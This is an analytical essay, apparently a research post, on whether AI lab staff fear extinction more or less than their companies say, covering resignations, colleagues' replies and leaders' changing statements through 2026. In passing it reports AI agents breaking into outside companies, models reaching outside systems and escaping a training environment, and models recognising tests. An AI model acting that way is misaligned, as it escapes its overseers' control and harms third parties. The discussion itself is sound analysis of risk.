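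According to Lichtenberg, Hinton told The New York Times on leaving that he had thought general AI was decades away but was lowering that estimate. He has since put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. In March he had called it "not inconceivable", which most people would take to mean a lower number, so he may have been softening his view. But he also told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. His beliefs and his freedom to speak changed within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from his public statements how much each affected what he said.

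Hinton wrote on X that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He evidently felt some constraint while he worked there. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so a grievance is an unlikely motive.

Even after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton adjusts the number he gives. In 2024 he said that his own reasoning alone would put the existential risk from AI above 50 percent, but that he usually says 10 to 20 because many people he knows think it is lower. If he gives weight to their opinions, 10 to 20 percent is his considered belief and there is no gap, but if he only wants to sound reasonable, he is still understating his view even though he no longer works for Google.

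Jan Leike had also described the danger publicly before he left OpenAI. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever announced their new safety team in a company post, where they wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody knew how to control it. In an interview that year, Leike put his p(doom) somewhere between 10 and 90 percent. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He hadn't raised his estimate of the risk, but he was now publicly criticizing his employer.

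Eleven days after posting his criticism of OpenAI, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, a competitor that gains if people think OpenAI is careless. But he posted it before OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity, so he may have been risking a lot of money.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, was freer to speak than most former employees. He had also been outspoken while he worked there. In a public debate on LessWrong in November 2023, five months before he resigned, he gave a median estimate of about four years until AI could do nearly all the jobs that people do remotely. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. As with Leike, the change he described when he left was in how much he trusted OpenAI.

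Kokotajlo went on to found a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone in one of the two endings. A forecaster with that reputation has some incentive to keep making alarming predictions, but in 2025 he publicly moved his forecasts to later, less alarming dates.

### Leavers who had said little

Steven Adler spent four years working on safety at OpenAI and left in November 2024. Two months later he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development these days". He wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family or retire, and said that no lab had a solution to alignment.

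Adler is a more plausible example of hidden fear than Hinton, Leike or Kokotajlo, because he gave far fewer public warnings as an employee. Three months before leaving, he was the lead author of a paper on how people could prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. We can't infer from that subject whether he feared extinction. He went from silence to alarm, so we can't tell what number he would have given for the risk in 2023. His phrase "these days" also suggests that his fear had grown recently. Since leaving, he has often criticized OpenAI's conduct. In October 2025, for example, he challenged the company in The New York Times to publish evidence for its claim that it had reduced the mental health risks of ChatGPT.

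Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". He attributed the peril to a series of connected crises, including AI, and gave no probability. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that at Anthropic he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said the same of himself and of society, so the accusation was mild, and he gave no example of a decision he thought wrong.

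Sharma had no obvious new employer to please. PC Gamer reports that he planned to study poetry and become "invisible". That makes him believable, but he revealed very little. The month before he left, he and colleagues published a study of how chatbots can distort users' beliefs and choices. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If he held a much darker view of Anthropic's models than that study suggests, he didn't describe it when he left.

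### Leaving without alarm

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment. He said a lack of support for that research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it. Leike, who also went to Anthropic, had said almost the opposite about OpenAI three months earlier. Schulman had taken over some of Leike's responsibilities, so he knew more about the work than most people but also had a reason to defend it.

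Schulman's views on AI risk seem to have been fairly steady, and he doesn't appear to have been holding anything back before he left OpenAI. In a podcast interview in May 2024, while still at the company, he said that if human-level AI arrived much sooner than expected, labs might need to slow down and agree on limits. Two years later, after changing employers twice, he signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote about the possible need for coordination.

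Quiet departures are easy to overlook. PC Gamer devoted an article to Sharma's letter but only a couple of sentences to Harsh Mehta, Behnam Neyshabur and Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic at around the same time and seemed to be staying in or near the AI industry. Readers who learn about departures from such coverage will overestimate how many people leave labs out of fear. But a polite farewell is weak evidence that someone isn't worried, since people who leave may want references or hold shares that they hope will rise.

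### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, at age 27. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting on X.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports the researcher's criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful as they were. If he is right, having a more worried workforce doesn't make a company slow down, and may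 even speed it up.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build superintelligence, and said he was leaving the industry.

Coxon told the Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He also said that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the labs. This claim is useful because other employees could confirm or deny it. If they confirmed it, that would suggest staff expect a decisive period soon, though people in a commercial race might use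 the same words about beating a rival.

Coxon ended by urging lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't answered the most important question for everyone else, which was what they should do about it.

His evidence about Anthropic was limited. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He had worked there for four months by that account, or about two if TechSpot is right that he joined in July, and had spent much longer at OpenAI. So he was calling Anthropic irresponsible for joining the race at all, and did not claim to have seen a particular reckless act.

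### Did he have other reasons to sound alarmed?

Money is an unlikely motive. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so a higher valuation for Anthropic wouldn't enrich him. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited until November and had the shares too. He did keep equity in OpenAI, so he could still gain if frightening talk raises the value of every AI company, as some critics believe. But he could also lose money if his accusations hurt OpenAI.

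He may have gained in other ways. Gizmodo reports that he was considering independent commentary on AI, or a job with an auditor or a transparency agency. Four weeks after resigning, he was due to testify to the New York City Council, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear and was urging AI whistleblowers to come forward. He could hardly have counted on any of this, since Sharma's resignation seven months earlier had reached an audience about a hundredth the size.

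A change of mind is harder to rule out. Six weeks before resigning, Coxon signed the mild request in *Pacing the Frontier*, but by September he was writing that two companies were gambling with everyone's lives.

Six weeks is a short time for anyone's beliefs to change that much, so the contrast is some of the best evidence, though not conclusive, that a mild statement from a serving employee can conceal a much stronger view. The July letter was a joint text that Coxon could only accept or refuse, although he could have added a comment, as 70 others did. Events were also moving fast, so his view may have changed. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its own models had gained access to outside systems during tests, as City AM reports. Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was a combination of models that were getting harder to monitor and the pressure to win. But he also said that models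 knowing when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", so he had probably known about it in July. A dated message from that month in which he said the labs were gambling with people's lives would settle whether he already held the stronger view.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Coxon's posts might have faded from attention, as Sharma's did, if his former colleagues had kept quiet. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10 percent. He added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best." According to City AM, he also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

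Coxon and Hubinger agreed on less than the headlines implied. Coxon wrote that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade, while Hubinger's estimate covers the period to 2036. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only 3 or 4 percentage points of it would fall before the decade ends. Hubinger said "greater than 10", and he may think the risk is concentrated in the next few years, but his estimate doesn't imply Coxon's timetable. In his famous sentence, Coxon described what other people believe and didn't give a probability of his own.

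Hubinger was not revealing a secret either. In November 2025 he had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier. Outsiders rarely learn of an internal text and a public one on the same subject, written by the same person at almost the same time. They can't see what he cut, but he put his main conclusion in the title of the public version and wrote in the text that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned". His position in September was much the same, but he added a number. He had thanked Samuel Marks, Joe Benton, Jan Leike and two of Anthropic's cofounders, among others, for their comments and discussions, so senior people knew he held these views.

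Marks, who leads another safety team, replied to Coxon in a thread, now archived online. He claimed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, but carry on because they have commercial incentives and believe that less responsible rivals would otherwise abuse the technology or develop it less safely. Researchers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, he wrote, but can't robustly align them. The plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

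He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter he had signed. The letter asks only for the tools to slow down.

Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. People at OpenAI expressed similar views. Nolan reports that two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. The Algorithmic Bridge lists him and Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, alongside Hubinger and Marks. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

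### Blunder or marketing?

Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a disastrous PR mistake or a calculated attempt to sell Anthropic's shares through fear. Both groups treat the post mainly as an act of the company, but he might have posted it simply because he thought it was true.

The marketing theory has an obvious basis, because Anthropic was weeks from a possible share sale and talk of doom had helped make it famous. The State of AI calls that observation fair but doubts the conclusion, since companies about to list control their communications to avoid this kind of publicity. Bankers trying to sell shares do not want headlines about a safety lead who says there is no plan. The political response was also a poor result for a marketing campaign. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders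 promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. A company would gain little from a ban on its own main project, even if it might welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals.

If the post was a mistake, the problem was its timing or tone, since Anthropic had already let Hubinger publish the substance. A long technical essay on a specialist forum reaches people who know the debate, while anyone can understand "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

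Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thought the posts were sincere, which made him angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that representatives of the company had admitted building something like a weapon of mass destruction and "declared that they have no interest in stopping". That is unfair to Marks, who said that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic and that many staff badly want to slow down.

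Newport makes a better argument about what the danger is. He thinks the engineers are describing a narrow class of AI agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days without supervision. He says the labs could stop developing these tomorrow with almost no effect on their projected revenue. His description fits the summer's break-ins well. But Hubinger had said he was worried about future superintelligence and thought current models posed little risk. Newport doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own. So he disagrees with Hubinger about the technology, but gives no reason to think Hubinger misreported his own belief.

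Anthropic's official response was blander than its staff's statements. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also said it supported a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models. In the remarks City AM printed, the spokesperson neither disputed nor repeated Hubinger's estimate. A reader who saw only "unprecedented risks" would probably not guess that the head of alignment science put the risk above one in ten.

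The investor Azeem Azhar, whom Deutscher quotes, wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of extinction had better appear in its S-1. The State of AI predicted that the company would describe that risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's filing did mention existential risks to humanity. That met Azhar's test, but the test was too easy, since a company that privately thought the danger was negligible would have had good legal reasons to include the same warning.

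### Did Coxon have to resign to say it?

Gizmodo reports that Coxon acknowledged he hadn't exposed a hidden belief, and that he told Time people need only look at the chief executives' public statements. That seems to conflict with his complaint that leaders sound measured in public and more frightened in private. Both can be true if leaders have publicly called extinction possible, but usually in milder terms than they use with colleagues. In that case, his complaint is that they soften their views rather than deny them, but he gave no example of a public and a private statement from the same person that would show how much.

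Hubinger, Marks and Benton are a rough comparison group for Coxon, because they spoke about the same danger in the same week without resigning. People who stayed at Anthropic also said that AI could kill everyone, and one of them gave a numerical estimate. Coxon's departure is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic prevents its staff from expressing fear of extinction. If only people who had left had said this, that would be a strong sign that employment kept the others quiet.

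The comparison is imperfect. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, where warning about danger is almost part of the job. Coxon trained models and had joined only months before, so he might have found it much riskier to say the same things. Hubinger and Marks also spoke after his posts had begun to spread, so they were joining a conversation already under way.

Coxon and those who stayed differed most in what they said about the company. He called Anthropic irresponsible, while Hubinger said it was trying its best and Marks explained why developers continue. Benton's comment, "broadly accurate," comes closest to endorsing the charge. Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap in which everyone involved seems to think the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone. Two people can accept that description and assign the same probability to extinction, yet disagree about whether it is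 right to stay. So Hubinger may have disagreed with Coxon about Anthropic, rather than privately agreeing and hiding it.

Leike and Kokotajlo fit the same pattern. Both had spoken about the dangers of advanced AI while working at OpenAI, and when they left they added that they no longer trusted the company to handle those dangers. Departure statements may therefore be more likely to reveal withheld criticism of employers than withheld estimates of risk. However, all of these people came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leaders had themselves called extinction possible. A researcher who left Meta or xAI and sounded far more worried than before would be stronger evidence of withheld risk estimates, especially if former colleagues agreed but would say so only anonymously.

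## Whether staff are more or less worried than their companies say

Lab staff may be more worried about AI than their companies' official statements suggest, or most may be less worried than their leaders' warnings suggest. The gap may also differ so much by company, seniority and job that it has no single direction.

| What outsiders could look at | If staff are more worried than official statements | If most staff are less worried than their leaders | If there is no single direction |
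|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous survey of a lab's whole staff | Average above what the public infers from the company | Average below the leaders' own figures | Above at some labs, below at others |
| Ordinary staff's private messages about AI | Graver than the company's statements | Calmer than the leaders' warnings, or about other things | Depends on the lab and the team |

Staff can be more worried than their company's official statements suggest and less worried than its chief executive, because official statements are often milder than the chief executive's personal warnings. At a hypothetical lab, press releases might suggest a 2 percent risk, while the chief executive says 20 percent and staff estimates average 8 percent.

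### Testimony that staff are more worried

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Axios wrote that its journalists had been talking for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who "sounded increasingly spooked and concerned". Early that year, by contrast, Axios had written that most people at these companies remained bullish about steering AI without damaging society, though it also quoted Hieu Pham of OpenAI as saying, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

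Staff may have become more worried over the summer, when AI agents broke into outside companies. The journalists may have talked to different people or asked different questions. Someone can also be alarmed by a 10 percent risk and still expect things to go well.

Dario Amodei has said that he is franker with staff than with the public. On a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered in February, he said he tries to tell employees the truth and avoid "the kind of defensive communication that often is necessary in public". He was talking about the company's direction and problems in general, and did not say that he hides a risk estimate. But if he is also franker about AI risk, Anthropic's staff hear a different account of it than the public does, and it may well be graver.

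Samuel Marks's claim that many staff badly want to slow down also suggests that staff are more worried than their companies say, but "many" could mean 300 people in a workforce of 5,000.

### Leo Gao's account of OpenAI

Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the fullest account of staff being less worried than their companies say, in an online discussion of why AI companies might act against their employees' wishes. Another participant took Gao to mean that most people at the labs don't take their leaders' warnings of extinction seriously. The participant called this "insane" and asked whether a taboo kept colleagues from discussing it.

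Gao thought the situation was normal and didn't require a taboo to explain it. Gao wrote that for most people a job is just a job, and that "most people do not really have strong beliefs" about where their work is leading. Gao doubted, for example, that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

Gao's claim is weaker than "most OpenAI staff think the risk is low". People who have never thought hard about extinction have no private view to hide. Gao was also applying a generalisation about workers everywhere to OpenAI, not reporting a survey of colleagues.

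Gao said OpenAI's workforce came to be like this partly because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. The company had also roughly doubled in size every year Gao had been there. At that rate, even if nobody left, half the staff would have been there for less than a year and three-quarters for less than two. Recruits from Google and Amazon had brought their old employers' cultures with them.

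One participant objected that if worried people avoid a company and those already inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out. The dispute is about who is to blame, but either way, the people who remain are less worried than those who left or never joined.

Coxon, who knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, complained that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes as he thought Anthropic's staff had. His complaint fits Gao's description.

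Neither Gao nor Coxon had an obvious motive to make OpenAI's staff look calm, since both wanted the industry to slow down. But both were unusually worried, and a person who thinks the world may end soon could easily mistake a colleague's moderate concern for indifference. Coxon's complaint was also about how deeply people felt the danger, and an engineer may sincerely put the risk at 10 percent but rarely think about it.

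### Does concern rise with seniority?

Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority across AI developers as a whole, though he presumably knows Anthropic best. He gave no figures.

If he is right, one reason may be that senior staff see more alarming results from unreleased models. Another may be that they joined early, when a larger share of recruits came from the AI safety community. Or they may feel freer to talk, in which case junior staff are just as worried but Marks doesn't hear about it.

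An anonymous survey could help to separate these explanations. If joining early explains the difference between senior and junior staff, long-serving junior staff should be more worried than newly hired senior staff. If freedom to talk explains it, the difference should shrink or vanish when staff answer anonymously.

Coxon said that executives and senior researchers soften their fears for the press. Marks and Coxon could both be right, because speakers can understate their own fears and still leave the public overestimating how worried staff are overall. Suppose a lab's 500 senior staff privately put the risk at 30 percent on average and its other 4,500 staff put it at 5 percent, for a company average of 7.5 percent. If only the senior staff speak publicly, and they soften their estimate to 15 percent, the public hears half of what the speakers believe but twice the company average.

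### How hiring changes a company's average

A company's average view can change a great deal without anyone changing their mind. The numbers in this example are invented. A lab starts with 200 people who put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent on average, then hires 4,800 people who average 4 percent. The new average is

(200 × 20 + 4,800 × 4) / 5,000 = 4.6 percent

The 200 early employees are as worried as ever. If they hold most of the senior jobs and give most of the interviews, the public will keep hearing the 20 percent figure. There are also more than enough of them to supply every anonymous quote in a long newspaper investigation.

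Resignations matter much less in this example. If half the early employees left in protest, the average would fall only from 4.6 to 4.3 percent.

Anthropic's recent history looks somewhat like this. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

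Five sources can't show what 5,000 people believe, and a weaker safety culture doesn't necessarily mean that staff think the risk is lower. But Anthropic has clearly grown very fast. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, half the staff arrived after about February 2026.

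It is less certain whether those newcomers are calmer than the early staff. Axios reported in August that, according to one source, Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Every candidate has a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A candidate who wants the job can guess the right answer, so the interview probably filters out fewer people than Anthropic would like. But someone who joins for the money may still think extinction is likely.

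Newcomers can also change their minds after they arrive. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article saying that Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established a "constellation of beliefs" at the company. If the essays, memos and talks raised each later hire's estimate in the invented example from 4 to 8 percent, the average would be about 8.5 percent instead of 4.6. That is still less than half the early employees' figure.

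Former employees know little about the company as it is now. Ivan Vendrov (2026), who had a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, warns in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that his memories lean towards emotionally intense moments, and that the company is now a huge organisation with "many silos and secrets". Current staff have a milder version of this problem. In a company of 5,000, an employee who knows 150 colleagues well enough to judge how worried they are knows 3 percent of the staff.

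### How leaders' tone has changed

Staff can also end up more or less worried than their leaders sound because the leaders change what they say. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely, has compiled lab leaders' statements about extreme risks. In its 2025 update, it judged that Sam Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings". The journalist Garrison Lovely compiled similar statements and reached the same conclusion. The table draws on both collections and adds two statements from 2026.

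| Date | What Altman said |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", but great companies will come first |
| January 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| December 2024 | Human-level AI will come sooner than most people think and "matter much less" |
| 2025 | Living through the arrival of superhuman AI will feel "impressive but manageable" |
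| July 2026 | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
| November 2026 | OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future |

Altman's tone softened and then hardened, but the quotes don't show that his beliefs changed. None of the quotes includes a probability. "Lights out" was his answer to a question about the worst case, and someone can think the worst case is extinction without expecting it. The 2015 remark was at least half a joke.

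Lovely notes that Altman's warnings faded as OpenAI got closer to profitability, which suggests a commercial motive. But by 2024 hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots without disaster, and Altman may have found that reassuring. His advice to lawmakers changed more sharply than his forecasts. In 2023 he asked senators for federal licensing and outside audits, and in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Competition from China could have changed his mind about licensing even if he still thought AI was just as dangerous.

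OpenAI's public statements also differed in tone. In November 2025, the company published a post that called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic", which was graver than the "manageable" essay that Altman, its chief executive, published on his blog the same year.

Amodei's tone changed in a similar way. In October 2023 he put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. The figure covered misuse and wars as well as AI that escapes control, so it was not purely an estimate of extinction, although news reports sometimes treat it as one. A year later, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said that he had never liked the term and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November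 2026 Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development.

The leaders had new reasons to worry in 2026. Besides the break-ins, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work in OpenAI's research organisation for every day of human work, Fortune (2026) reported in September. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that Altman told a company-wide meeting that month that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps alongside other labs. Within days he was publicly supporting "pacing". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he said it would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. He also said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

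Altman therefore told his staff and the public roughly the same thing in the same week. This is only weak evidence against a gap, since anyone who addresses thousands of employees should expect a reporter to hear about it.

Actions that set a company back are better evidence of concern than speeches. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Both steps suggest real worry, but they don't show how much. Six weeks is a short delay. OpenAI paused after an agent had escaped from a training environment, and a company that feared only lawsuits might have paused then too.

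On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal has not required OpenAI to give anything up so far, and Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

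Because of these changes, staff can seem more or less worried than their company depending on the date. If the average OpenAI employee had put the risk at 8 percent ever since 2023, that employee would probably have seemed calmer than Altman in January 2023, more worried than him in 2025 and calmer again by the end of 2026.

### The same researcher at four companies

Whether staff are more or less worried than their company says also depends on the company. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent would be less worried than the chief executive of Anthropic, whose leaders often warn of extreme risks, but would have been more worried than Yann LeCun, who called fears of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024 when he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

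The Future of Life Institute found no public information from xAI about extreme risks, but the company's owner, Elon Musk, has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. A researcher there could be more worried than the company sounds and less worried than its owner. Comparing staff with their company is just as difficult at Google DeepMind, where the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, regularly discusses extreme risks in interviews, while Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said at a 2025 summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

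So even if staff at every lab held the same views, they would be more worried than their company says at some labs and less worried at others. Their views probably differ too, since people choose employers partly based on what the employers say about AI.

### Which possibility the testimony favours

The testimony weakly favours the view that the answer differs between companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most staff are probably less worried than their leaders sounded by late 2026. Gao and Coxon both describe an OpenAI workforce that had not taken the danger to heart, and Marks's remark implies that junior staff are less worried than senior staff, whom they usually outnumber. At Meta and Google, where top executives have sounded much more relaxed, a moderately worried employee could easily be more worried than the company sounds, though hardly anyone there has described what colleagues think.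 Nearly all of this evidence comes from the impressions of a few people, most of whom are unusually worried. An anonymous survey with a high response rate at two of these companies would be better evidence than all of this testimony.
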